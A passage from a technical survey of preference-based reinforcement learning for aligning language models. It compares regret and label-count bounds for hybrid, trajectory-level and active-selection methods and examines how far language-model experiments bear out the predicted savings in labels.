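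The argument for a further benefit from new labels is informal. As the main agent approaches π*, its comparisons with π_ref should increasingly measure u, so Xiong and colleagues "expect" much better coverage than the old dataset provides. The exchange rate above supports this in the ideal case where the main agent is already π*: N₁ new labels would then bring the squared uncertainty below about 1/N₁, however poor the old dataset. A full proof would have to show how soon the main agent gets close enough to π*.

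The explicit bound also assumes the old dataset is about as large as the new one. Xiong and colleagues consider this realistic, since Llama 2's training combined 1.5 million old comparisons with 1.4 million new ones.

### Counting the directions left to explore

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to quantify the saving in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*. Their method, HPO, keeps XPO's exploration bonus but fits each round's policy to h pairs drawn at random from the old dataset as well as all the new pairs. (Song and colleagues' HyPO has the same full name but collects no new labels.) Up to logarithmic factors, HPO's bound on the shortfall after T new labels is XPO's bound with the coverability C_cov replaced by (1 + h/T) · S.

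The exploration coefficient S sums, over the rounds, how large a new policy's errors on its own responses can be relative to its errors on the data so far. Old labels reduce S because a candidate policy that contradicts them has larger errors on the data. The drawback of including them is the factor 1 + h/T.

The theorem has no coverage condition. For linear rewards, let λ_i be the variance of the old pairs' feature differences in direction i, and let d_hyb be the number of directions in which this variance is below about 1/T. With h of order T, Bose and colleagues give a shortfall of order

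R · e^(2R) · √(d · d_hyb/T).

The old dataset can help even if it contains no good responses, because comparisons between poor responses can measure features that good responses share.

Bose and colleagues prove that every purely offline learner has a shortfall of at least order √(d²/n) on some problem with n labels, and that every purely online learner has a shortfall of at least order √(d²/T) on some problem. Ignoring the factor R²e^(4R) in HPO's label count, its rate is better than both bounds when d_hyb is much smaller than d. The bounds don't apply to learners that have both kinds of data, so the best possible hybrid rate remains open.

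In the ten-feature example, λ_i is 0.2 in five directions and zero in the other five. With d_hyb = 5, the formula halves the number of new labels, just as the direct count did. But the proof supports a smaller saving. It first bounds S by the sum over all directions of

2 · log( 1 + 4T/(V_max² + h · λ_i) ),

and then drops the well-covered directions, although each still contributes a constant. With T = 10,000 and V_max, XPO's limit on the size of implicit rewards, set to 1, the full sum gives:

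| Old pairs used, h | Each tested direction | Each untested direction | (1 + h/T) · S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 212 |
| 700 | 11.3 | 21.2 | 174 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 273 |

The best h is about 700, which saves about 18% of the labels. Setting h = T gives a worse bound than you would get by ignoring the old dataset. The saving approaches 50% as T grows, but so slowly that it is only 37% at a trillion labels.

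HPO may do better than its bound. Bose and colleagues simulated a problem with 500 responses and 100 features, starting from 500 existing pairs, too few for offline methods to find a good policy. HPO reached a smaller shortfall than online DPO and VPO with the same total number of labels, including the existing ones.

### Starting from expert demonstrations

Old data can also consist of example answers. Language models usually learn to imitate such answers before preference training begins. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this order for tasks with several steps. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, imitates n expert demonstrations and then considers only policies whose behaviour is within a distance of order 1/√n of the imitation. It requests comparisons between the policies in this set that it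 is least certain about. The regret over T comparisons is of order

√( T · log(1 + T/n) ) + √( T/(n · p) ),

where p is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert reaches any situation and takes a particular action there. For varied text p is tiny, which makes the second term large.

For a fixed T the bound goes to zero as n grows, but imitation alone explains much of this. Every policy in the set falls short of the expert by at most order 1/√n, so T rounds with no learning at all would cost at most order T/√n. For T = 10,000, ignoring constants and the second term:

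| Demonstrations n | With comparisons | Imitation only: T/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 215 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 155 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |

By these bounds, comparisons help substantially only when they outnumber the demonstrations.

The theorem assumes that the demonstrations come from the best policy. If the expert is competent but not optimal, more demonstrations shrink the set of policies around the wrong one and eventually exclude the best, and comparisons within the set cannot correct this. Macuglia and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the set is too small, and found that weaker demonstrations helped less.

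### Raters of unknown competence

The people who labelled an old dataset may have been careless or misunderstood what users want. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) models both problems. The rater's weights ϑ equal the true weights θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/k in each coordinate. The rater then prefers the first response with probability σ(s · ⟨ϑ, z⟩), where z is the difference between the two responses' features. A larger k means the rater knows the true weights better, and a larger s means the rater chooses more consistently.

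Posterior sampling for preference learning (PSPL) uses the old labels to compute a posterior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each new query, it draws two reward functions from the posterior, finds the best policy for each, and compares the two policies' responses. While the best policy is still uncertain, the two draws tend to lead to different policies.

In a one-step problem with A responses, N old labels and K new ones, Agnihotri and colleagues bound the final policy's shortfall by order √(A · q/K), where q shrinks exponentially with N. The bound is also smaller when the rater is more competent. If the rater errs at most 27% of the time, q is about e^(−N/10), so 100 old labels make the bound about 130 times smaller.

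This cannot hold for every dataset, because q contains no measure of coverage. If the old labels almost never involve response a, they cannot show whether a is better than b and c, and one new comparison would not be enough to tell. Yet the bound goes to zero as N grows, even with K = 1. The proof in effect assumes that every old comparison is informative about every decision the best policy makes.

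PSPL also needs values for s and k. The learner can estimate s from the labels, but Agnihotri and colleagues note that k is hard to estimate because one rater provides only one draw of ϑ. In their simulations, wrong values made PSPL perform worse, though it still outperformed earlier algorithms. Even with unlimited labels from one rater, the learner can determine ϑ but not θ.

### Borrowing imperfect reward models

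A team may also have reward models built for other purposes, such as a score for similarity to an expert's summary. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, study a learner with W such models of unknown quality. Each model defines a KL-regularized policy that the learner can sample from. They prove that the coverage of π* by any candidate policy π is at most

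1 + F · (J(π*) − J(π))/β, with F of order e^(2R/β).

A policy with a small enough shortfall therefore also covers π* well, so the learner can use estimated value to choose which policy to sample from. Without regularization, a small shortfall doesn't guarantee good coverage. For example, a policy that always gives the second-best response may have a tiny shortfall even though it never produces the best one.

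The TPO algorithm uses an online method such as XPO in a fraction α of the rounds. In the other rounds, it samples from the candidate policy with the highest estimated value. The candidates include the borrowed policies and a policy trained offline on all the labels so far. TPO estimates the borrowed policies' values optimistically, so that each gets a trial, and the offline policy's value pessimistically.

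If the best borrowed policy has shortfall Δ, the regret is of order W√T until T reaches about W²/Δ². With four models (W = 4) and Δ = 0.1, this stage lasts 1,600 rounds and the bound reaches 160, ignoring factors that depend on R. XPO's corresponding bound, √(C_cov · T), is about 1,260 if C_cov is 1,000. A better borrowed model makes this stage longer. Finding out which models are poor also adds regret of at most order e^(2R) · √(WT) in total.

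In the long run the regret is of order √T, with no factor for the complexity of the policy class. But this requires the data to cover π* almost perfectly, and the coverage bound guarantees such coverage only after at least about e^(4R/β) rounds, which is about 10¹⁷ when R = 1 and β = 0.1. If the borrowed models are poor, the regret bound can also be 1/α times as large as the online method's. Huang and colleagues set α = e^(−R/β) in their main corollary, so this factor is about 22,000 for the same R and β.

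### When old labels mislead

The guarantees for HPO and for Xiong and colleagues' method assume that the old and new annotators share one reward function. Suppose that current users value one response 0.3 above another, while the old annotators valued it 0.2 below. With 10,000 old labels and 1,000 new ones on this pair, a joint fit gives roughly the weighted average, −0.15, and the learner picks the response that current users like less. The new labels alone would estimate the difference with a standard error of about 0.06 and would almost certainly give the correct ranking. With the old labels included, the learner needs about 6,700 new ones to reverse the ranking.

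Exploration doesn't correct this error because the learner computes its uncertainty from the features of the labelled pairs. It is therefore most confident where old labels are plentiful, and it requests few new ones there. Relabelling some of the old pairs would reveal the problem. In this example, the response won 45% of comparisons with the old annotators but wins 57% with current users, and 400 new labels on the pair would be enough to detect the difference.

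## What changes when comparisons are between multi-step trajectories?

Suppose the model tutors the child over several turns instead of giving one answer. Its first explanation affects what the child asks next, and the annotator compares two finished lessons.

Such a lesson is one H-step episode of a decision process. At step h the learner is in one of S states (what the child has understood so far) and chooses one of A actions (the next message). The next state follows a transition distribution P(s_(h+1) | s_h, a_h), which reflects how the child responds. A trajectory τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H) has a reward r(τ), which is usually the sum of the per-step rewards r(s_h, a_h). The annotator prefers τ to τ′ with probability σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)). The value of a policy is the average reward of its trajectories. Most papers on this problem leave out the KL term.

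### Credit and access

If two lessons differ in ten messages, a label shows which lesson was better overall but not which messages made it better. Determining this is the credit assignment problem. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a regression. It represents each trajectory by a vector x that counts the visits to each state-action pair. The trajectory's reward is then ⟨r, x⟩, where r lists the unknown rewards of all SA pairs. A label comparing two trajectories with vectors x and x′ provides information about r only in the direction x − x′.

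The second difficulty is that annotators can compare only trajectories the learner has produced, whereas a learner with a list of responses can submit any two for comparison. If reaching a state takes the right one of four actions ten times in a row, a learner that acts at random gets there about once in a million episodes. Until then, it cannot use labels to learn that state's value.

When transitions are random, a policy can also lose most comparisons despite having the higher average reward. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while another always earns 0.01. If annotators always prefer the trajectory with the higher reward, the second policy wins 90% of the time, although the first has ten times its average reward. The same can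 happen with Bradley–Terry labels when the reward range is large. If all rewards are multiplied by 100, the first policy wins only 34% of comparisons. A learner that fits rewards to individual trajectories can still identify the better policy, but only if it is given the function that relates reward differences to win probabilities.

### Regret bounds for trajectory comparisons

Dueling posterior sampling (DPS), by Novoseller and colleagues, keeps one probability distribution over the transitions and another over the rewards. For each comparison, it draws two complete models of the task, much as PSPL draws two reward functions. It then runs the best policy for each model and requests a label.

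The proof bounds the ratio between the squared regret of a round and the information the round provides about which policy is best. When the learner knows the transitions, this ratio is at most SA/2 for one of the two policies. There are at most A^(SH) deterministic policies, so identifying the best one takes at most SH · log A units of information. Over N episodes, the regret of that policy is therefore at most

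√( (SA/2) · SH · log A · N ).

When the transitions are unknown, the result holds only asymptotically, so it doesn't give how many labels are needed to reach a target ε. The result also assumes that win probabilities are linear in the reward difference.

Xu and colleagues proved the first guarantee for a finite number of comparisons. Their method works backwards from the last step. At each state it runs a dueling bandit algorithm over the actions, following each action with the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. To reach that state, the learner runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there, which needs no preference labels. With total reward at most 1, the method needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, within a factor of H² of the lower bound. It assumes that a policy with higher value wins more than half its comparisons,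 by a margin proportional to the difference in value, which rules out gambles like the one above.

A second version of the method uses more comparisons, HS²A/ε², to reduce the number of steps in the environment. The reduction becomes noticeable only at small ε, because both step counts include a term of order S⁴AH³/ε. With 100 states, that term dominates both counts until ε falls below about 0.01.

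Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, allow the reward to depend on the whole trajectory, through d known features. A lesson might lose value if the tutor uses the same example twice, for instance, and the best policy then has to remember what it has said. If the learner knows the transitions, only the d weights are left to learn, and regret over T rounds is of order Hd√T, times a factor that does not depend on H, d or T. With unknown transitions it is of order

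(√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH).

For d = H = A = 10 and S = 1,000, this is about 3,800√T. About 90% of that comes from the terms containing S, which arise from learning the environment. The algorithm nevertheless requests a label in every round.

Large state spaces require function classes instead of lists of states. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) assume that the transitions and the preference function belong to known classes with bounded eluder dimension, and that some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. Their algorithm, PbOP, keeps a set of policies that could still be near-optimal and compares the most informative pair. Its regret grows as √T and is close to a lower bound for linear classes. This regret is measured in win probability. For logistic preferences, their bound on the eluder dimension grows with κ², so the exponential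 dependence on the reward range remains.

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, work with action values, the total reward from taking an action and then playing optimally. In each round, their algorithm samples an action-value function from the posterior, runs the best policy for it, and compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. The main analysis assumes known transitions and requires enlarging the function class to include every posterior the algorithm might produce. They point out that for a finite class, this enlargement can make the regret bound linear in T.

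The table leaves out constants and logarithms in T. T counts rounds, each with two trajectories and one label.

| Source | Transitions | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novoseller and colleagues | unknown, S states | reward sums over steps; linear win probabilities | average regret S√(2An · log A) over n steps, asymptotically |
| Xu and colleagues | unknown, S states | better policies win by a proportional margin | shortfall ε after H²SA/ε² comparisons |
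| Pacchiano and colleagues | known | logistic preferences, d trajectory features | regret Hd√T, up to a factor independent of H, d and T |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | unknown, S states | the same | regret (√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH) |
| Chen and colleagues | unknown, general class | some policy wins at least half the time against every other | regret polynomial in d and H, times √T, in win probability |
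| Feng and Fu | known | action values in a suitable class; known prior | average regret κH√(dT · log N) |

In the last two rows d is a measure of the function class's complexity, and N is the bracketing number of the enlarged class.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

All these algorithms are designed specifically for preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that a learner can often use an existing algorithm for numerical rewards instead. Their preference-to-reward interface, P2R, supplies the numbers:

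1. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory τ₀ as a fixed opponent.
2. When the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, compute r(τ) − r(τ₀) under every reward function that still fits the labels.
3. If the results all agree to within 2ε₀, return one of them without requesting a label.
4. Otherwise, have annotators compare τ with τ₀ m times. Invert σ to convert the share of wins into a reward difference, return that number, and discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

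The algorithm never learns the reward of τ₀, but it needs only reward differences. It needs annotators only where plausible rewards disagree, as does the query rule in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*.

To count the labels, let d be the eluder dimension of the reward class, with a free constant added to each reward. Step 4 can then occur only about d times, because each occurrence is a trajectory on which functions that agree about the earlier measurements still disagree. The errors of all these measurements must together stay small, so each needs a squared error of order ε₀²/d. An average of m labels has an error of about 1/√m in win probability and at most κ/√m in reward, which makes m about κ²d/ε₀². The total is of order

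κ² · d² / g²,

where g = 2ε₀ is the largest error in the rewards that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate while still finding a policy within ε of the best.

The formula does not include the number of episodes, so a run of a billion episodes needs no more labels than a run of a million if d, κ and g are the same. Annotators work in only about d batches. However, the label count depends on g, the error the algorithm can tolerate. Algorithms for small finite environments tolerate errors of order ε/H, which keeps the label count manageable. Wang and colleagues also show that any algorithm needing C episodes can be made to tolerate errors of order 1/C, but with such a small g the label count grows as C².

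The fixed opponent is another weakness, because a random policy's trajectory will usually be too poor to help distinguish good trajectories from one another. When each step's reward can range from 0 to 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by as much as H, which makes κ about e^H, or 22,000 for ten steps. The label count depends on κ².

Wang and colleagues also adapt one algorithm directly to preferences, which reduces the dependence on the reward's eluder dimension from cubic to linear for trajectory comparisons. But the adapted algorithm collects a label in every iteration, so its label count again depends on how hard the environment is to learn. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly takes an algorithm that learns from one score per trajectory and adapts it to comparisons, with the same sample-complexity guarantee.

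The reduction requires a known σ with a positive slope everywhere on the relevant range. Wang and colleagues prove that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to identify. Suppose one tutoring policy leads to an excellent lesson or a poor one with equal probability, and another always leads to an average lesson. Noiseless comparisons reveal the order of the three lessons, but choosing between the policies requires knowing how much the lessons differ in quality.

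Wang and colleagues use a different reduction for preferences with cycles. When preferences depend only on the final states, two copies of an algorithm that can handle changing rewards play against each other, and each label gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0. If each copy's regret after K episodes is at most B√K, then 16B²/ε² comparisons are enough to find an approximate equilibrium.

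### Trajectories first, labels afterwards

P2R still needs annotators available while it runs. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with the REGIME algorithm, which collects all trajectories before requesting any labels.

REGIME first explores the environment without rewards until its model of the transitions is accurate enough to predict the average features of any policy's trajectories. It then repeatedly chooses the pair of policies whose difference in average features is most uncertain given the pairs already chosen. This is greedy experimental design, applied to policies because the learner can't pick trajectories directly. After running each pair once, it sends all the resulting trajectories to annotators in a single batch, fits the reward by maximum likelihood, and computes the best policy for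 that reward in the learned model.

For finite environments with d reward features per step, the two costs are, leaving out the horizon and the scale of the rewards:

| | Trajectory pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling RL | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² |
| REGIME | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

With S = 1,000, A = d = 10, κ = 9.5 and ε = 0.1, both methods need about 10 billion pairs of trajectories. Dueling RL needs a label for every pair, whereas REGIME needs only about 900,000 labels. This reduction matters in a simulator, where episodes are easy to generate and labeling is nearly all the work. It hardly helps in a task with real children, because the 10 billion pairs of lessons would still have to take place. These figures also omit large factors, since the explicit label bound grows as H⁵.

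The number of trajectories need not depend on S. In linear decision processes, where both transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, a version of REGIME replaces S²Ad with a polynomial in d and H and needs the same number of labels.

Because REGIME collects data without using rewards, the same trajectories can serve several reward functions, such as one for clarity and one for patience. But it can't use early answers to concentrate on good trajectories, and it uses labels on directions that turn out not to matter for the best policy.

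Zhan and colleagues also address the exponential growth of κ with the length of the task. Annotators compare two actions in the same state instead of two trajectories, judging each action by how much reward would follow if the learner acted optimally afterwards. The relevant reward range is then the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. If ten steps are worth up to 1 each but one wrong action never loses more than 2, κ falls from 22,000 to 9.5 and κ² falls by a factor of about five million. However, the annotators' task is harder because they have to predict how the best policy would continue.

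### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

A learner with a fixed dataset can't visit states that are missing from it, so the data must already cover what the learner needs. Suppose a task has 40 steps with two possible actions at each, and the policy that collected the data chose every action at random. The best policy follows one particular sequence of actions, which makes up one in 2⁴⁰ of the data, or about one trajectory in a trillion, so the density ratio for whole trajectories is about 10¹². At each step, though, half the data contain the right action, so the ratio for single state–action pairs, C_sa, is only 2.

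*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that the smaller ratio can be the relevant one. If every trajectory has a noisy score whose average is the sum of its step rewards, the shortfall after n trajectories is of order

H² · √(C_sa/n).

In the 40-step task, let e_h be the error in the estimated reward difference between the two actions at step h. For two random trajectories, the mean squared error in the predicted reward difference is half the sum of the e_h². Errors at different steps can't cancel in this average, so a model that predicts the data well must be accurate at every step. The learner can therefore build the best sequence from steps it has seen in different trajectories.

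The factor H² arises in this task because a total between 0 and H can have noise of order H. This leaves an error of about H/√n in each step's reward, and these errors add up over the 40 steps. Ren and Xie prove a matching lower bound of order H⁴/ε² trajectories, in a problem with deterministic transitions, two actions and C_sa at most 2. A known lower bound for data with a separate reward at each step is H³/ε², so the extra factor of H comes from seeing only the total.

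Ren and Xie's algorithm finds the rewards and action values that fit the data but rate the current policy as low as possible, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values, and repeats. For preference data, it replaces the squared error on scores with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The rate still depends on H, C_sa and n in the same way, but is multiplied by constants that describe how informative comparisons are when rewards range from 0 to H. Ren and Xie treat these constants as fixed, but the smallest slope of the logistic function over that range shrinks exponentially as H grows.

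The guarantee assumes that the reward class contains the true step rewards and that the class of action values is closed under the update that computes them from one step to the next. Its most important assumption is that a trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards. Suppose instead that a trajectory scores 1 if all 40 actions are right and 0 otherwise. C_sa is still 2, but almost every trajectory in the data fails, and two failures look equally good to an annotator however many steps each got right. Ren and Xie prove that with such scores any offline learner can need on the order of 2^H trajectories. For H = 40, their bound requires about 275 billion trajectories to bring the worst-case expected shortfall below 1/8. When the score is a sum of step rewards, H⁴C_sa/ε² is about 5 million for a shortfall of 1 out of a possible 40, ignoring constants.

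### Why text generation is the easier case

A language model writing a single response also acts in steps. The state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and each action appends a token. This transition is deterministic and known to the learner, so the terms for learning an unknown environment, such as S²Ad in the count for Dueling RL, disappear. The learner can also return to any partial response and continue it differently, which takes some computation.

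Deterministic transitions also remove the problem of gambles. A policy can then produce the best response every time, so ranking the responses is enough to identify the policy with the highest reward. Xu and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons satisfy their assumption in this case if the better trajectory wins with the same probability above one half in every pair. The KL-regularized solution still depends on the size of the reward differences.

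The learner can therefore treat a whole response as one action, which is why most of the theory for language models uses bandits. XPO's guarantee extends to individual tokens for the same reason. But good responses can still be extremely rare under the reference policy, and the learner gets one label for hundreds of tokens.

A tutoring conversation has only part of this advantage. The model can rewrite its own message any number of times, but only the child, or a good simulation of one, can supply the reply. Each new attempt therefore requires another interaction, even if nobody labels it.

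## Do the predicted savings appear in language-model experiments?

Testing directly for a saving in labels would mean training two learners to the same quality and comparing how many labels each used. Few language-model experiments do this. Most fix the number of rounds and compare final scores, and nearly all replace human annotators with a reward model or another language model.

### On-policy labels against a fixed dataset

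Kim and colleagues compare DPO on new responses with DPO on a fixed dataset in two tasks. In the first, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model summarizes Reddit posts, and a larger reward model supplies the labels. In each of five rounds, the on-policy learner generates two new responses to every prompt and has them labelled. The offline learner makes five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model's win rate and reward rise well above the offline model's, which level off early and decline after the first pass.

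By the end, the on-policy learner has received five labels per prompt and the offline learner only one, so some of the gap may come from having more data. A baseline with five rounds of labelled pairs from the original model would separate the effect of more data from the effect of on-policy sampling.

The second task is general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with a reward model as labeller. The benchmark is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo acts as judge and compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

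| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% | 43.5% |

On-policy labelling ends about 4 points ahead by the length-controlled measure, but it needs two rounds of labels to catch up on raw win rate. The steady rise is consistent with each batch improving the coverage of the next. But Kim and colleagues did not vary the batch size or measure coverage, so the experiment does not test the theorem's batch-size threshold or convergence rate.

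One experiment tests the warning about replacing the reference policy after every round. REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward-model scores, makes this replacement. Its length-controlled win rate peaks at 43.8% in the third round and falls to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already built into the new reference keeps improving and reaches 44.1%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but by the end it is only about one percentage point.

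### Do exploration bonuses save labels?

Chen and colleagues compare iterative DPO, which explores passively, with XPO and their own SE-POPO. All three start from Llama-3-8B-SFT, use UltraFeedback prompts (a standard collection of instructions) and train for three rounds on labels from a reward model. The win rates on held-out prompts, judged by the same reward model, are:

| Round | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
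|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |

If the rounds are equally large and the score rises steadily within the last one, these figures suggest that, roughly, SE-POPO needs about 6% fewer labels than DPO to reach DPO's final score, and XPO needs about 4% fewer. Score differences of a point or less could also come from variation between runs.

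The gap is wider on AlpacaEval 2.0, where length-controlled win rates are 36.1% for DPO, 38.2% for XPO and 40.1% for SE-POPO. Chen and colleagues give this benchmark less weight because its judge is not the labeller used in training. Both bonuses also produce slightly longer answers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus term lowering the probability of the comparison responses.

The exploration bonus affects the collected responses in only two of the three rounds, because the first batch comes from the initial model. The bonus also changes the training loss directly, so the final score reflects both effects. Training plain DPO on the pairs that SE-POPO collected would show how much of the gain comes from better data.

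These runs also do not reach the conditions under which theory predicts a large advantage. Passive DPO improved in every round and showed no sign of the long stall that Xie and colleagues proved can occur when the best response is extremely rare. SE-POPO's main theoretical advantage is its polynomial dependence on the reward range, but the experiment uses one reward model and does not vary the range.

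Results are mixed for COPO, which adds a larger bonus for responses unlike those already sampled. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) compares an adapted version of COPO with online DPO, using equal numbers of labels. With Llama-3.2-1B, the length-controlled win rate is 11.1% for COPO and 8.8% for online DPO. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rates are nearly equal, at 12.5% for COPO and 12.9% for online DPO. With Llama-3-8B, COPO's is lower, at 38.9% against 40.5%.

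The general exploratory bonus has no theoretical bound on the number of labels, so higher scores would not confirm a predicted saving. DEPO spreads comparisons more evenly, but that does not show how many labels it saves.

### A tenfold saving, and a projected thousandfold one

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They train a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scores the two responses, and a random draw with Bradley–Terry probabilities decides the label. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their best algorithm matches an offline two-stage learner that uses 200,000.

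For each prompt, the algorithm samples 16 responses from the current policy. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to a shared reward model, predicts the win probability for every pair, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. It updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. This schedule is much closer to the theory's setting, in which labels are collected one at a time, than a run with three rounds.

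The algorithm behind the tenfold figure differs from the offline learner in that it uses current responses, updates continually and selects uncertain pairs. It also adds a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. Without that constant, performance eventually collapsed, and the theory's bounds don't explain this collapse. The best test of uncertainty alone is the comparison with Asghari and colleagues' ordinary online learner, which labels a random pair from the same 16 responses. Choosing uncertain pairs did better, so it contributes to the saving, but the tenfold figure doesn't measure its effect alone.

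Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million labels would match 1 billion offline labels. To get this figure, they fit the win rate after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. For the offline learner, this extends the curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset they tested. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold one at 1 million requires the equivalent number of offline labels to grow as about n^2.2.

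The tenfold saving was observed, but the thousandfold saving is a projection from fitted curves, and the theory gives no reason to expect it. In the bounds for on-policy DPO, the ratio of offline to on-policy labels levels off once label noise limits both learners. The fitted formula also lets every win rate approach 100%, which may be impossible if rewards are bounded. For example, if no policy's reward can exceed the baseline's by more than 5, the win rate cannot exceed 99.3%. The projected saving depends on the choice of curve because it is very sensitive to how the two curves flatten near such a limit.

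### When simple rules beat dueling bandits

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to choose which two responses to compare while holding the prompts fixed. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight models each write a response, a selection rule picks two, and a language-model judge decides which is better. Melikidze and colleagues then use the dataset to train Tulu 3 8B with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy score averages four benchmarks.

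| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two likely best responses | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB: a strong response and its closest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible quality gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DRTS: one likely best, one likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
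| DeltaQwen: a large and a small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The first three rules after random selection come from research on dueling bandits, and all three produce worse policies than random selection does. DeltaUCB and DRTS, which look for pairs with a large difference in quality, produce better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random selection and the dueling-bandit rules do with 60,000. The saving is smaller for reward models, which need about 40,000 labels to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

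These results are weaker evidence against the advice to compare two good responses than they seem. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are designed to find the best response with little regret. Melikidze and colleagues confirm that both methods find good responses, and that the resulting pairs differ too little in quality to be useful for training. The final policy also learns from a fixed set of other models' responses, so the experiments do not test on-policy exploration.

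The linear model helps explain why close pairs can be poor training data. The information in a label depends on the slope of the logistic function and the size of the feature difference. Two very similar answers have a steep slope but a small feature difference. If the feature difference grows in a fixed direction, the information about the weight in that direction peaks at a reward difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A moderately large gap can therefore be more informative than a near-tie, although ranking two nearly equal responses still requires a precise estimate of their reward difference.

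DeltaQwen complicates any claim about label savings because it has the highest policy gain but uses no labels. It assumes that the larger model's response is better. Its advantage comes mainly from AlpacaEval, and its data are poor for training reward models. The ranking also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, another DPO alternative, DeltaQwen drops sharply, while random selection and double Thompson sampling do well on large datasets.

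### A test with human labels

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses human preferences from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. The learner fits a linear reward to features from a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and requests labels in batches of 50. The paper compares random selection, D-optimal design and three other rules with its own greedy rule, which favours uncertain pairs that still look close.

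Averaged over 50 train–test splits, the greedy rule gives more accurate predictions of held-out human preferences than all five baselines. D-optimal design does well early but improves little later, because this implementation doesn't use the labels to choose pairs. A rule that always picks the pair estimated to be closest starts slowly but nearly catches up with the greedy rule. This pattern fits the theory, in which early labels are most useful for covering the feature space and later ones for settling close comparisons.

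The paper also tests whether a better reward model picks better responses, by having each model choose among eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Judged by two larger reward models, the greedy rule does better on average, but some confidence intervals include zero, and the advantage over D-optimal design is small. The experiment does not train a policy on the learned reward.

This setup most closely matches a theoretical setting, with a linear reward and a pool of comparisons known in advance. But the greedy rule has a guarantee only for a special case. The paper tests a modified version of the algorithm that has the general guarantee, in a simulation with 100 comparisons and 15 features. The modified version reuses all earlier labels.

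### Declining labels that the model can predict

Singhal and colleagues measure savings in labels most directly. Their algorithm, AERO, generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each of 20 reward-model heads votes for the best. If the votes disagree enough, the learner requests a label. Otherwise it picks the pair it is most confident about and labels that pair itself. The main baseline is SEA, the method from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, which also explores with an ensemble and supplies some of its own labels. Each cell gives the number of requested labels and the final length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0:

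| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64,000; 8.8% | 45,300; 11.5% | 27,300; 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64,000; 12.9% | 45,300; 14.2% | 31,500; 15.3% |
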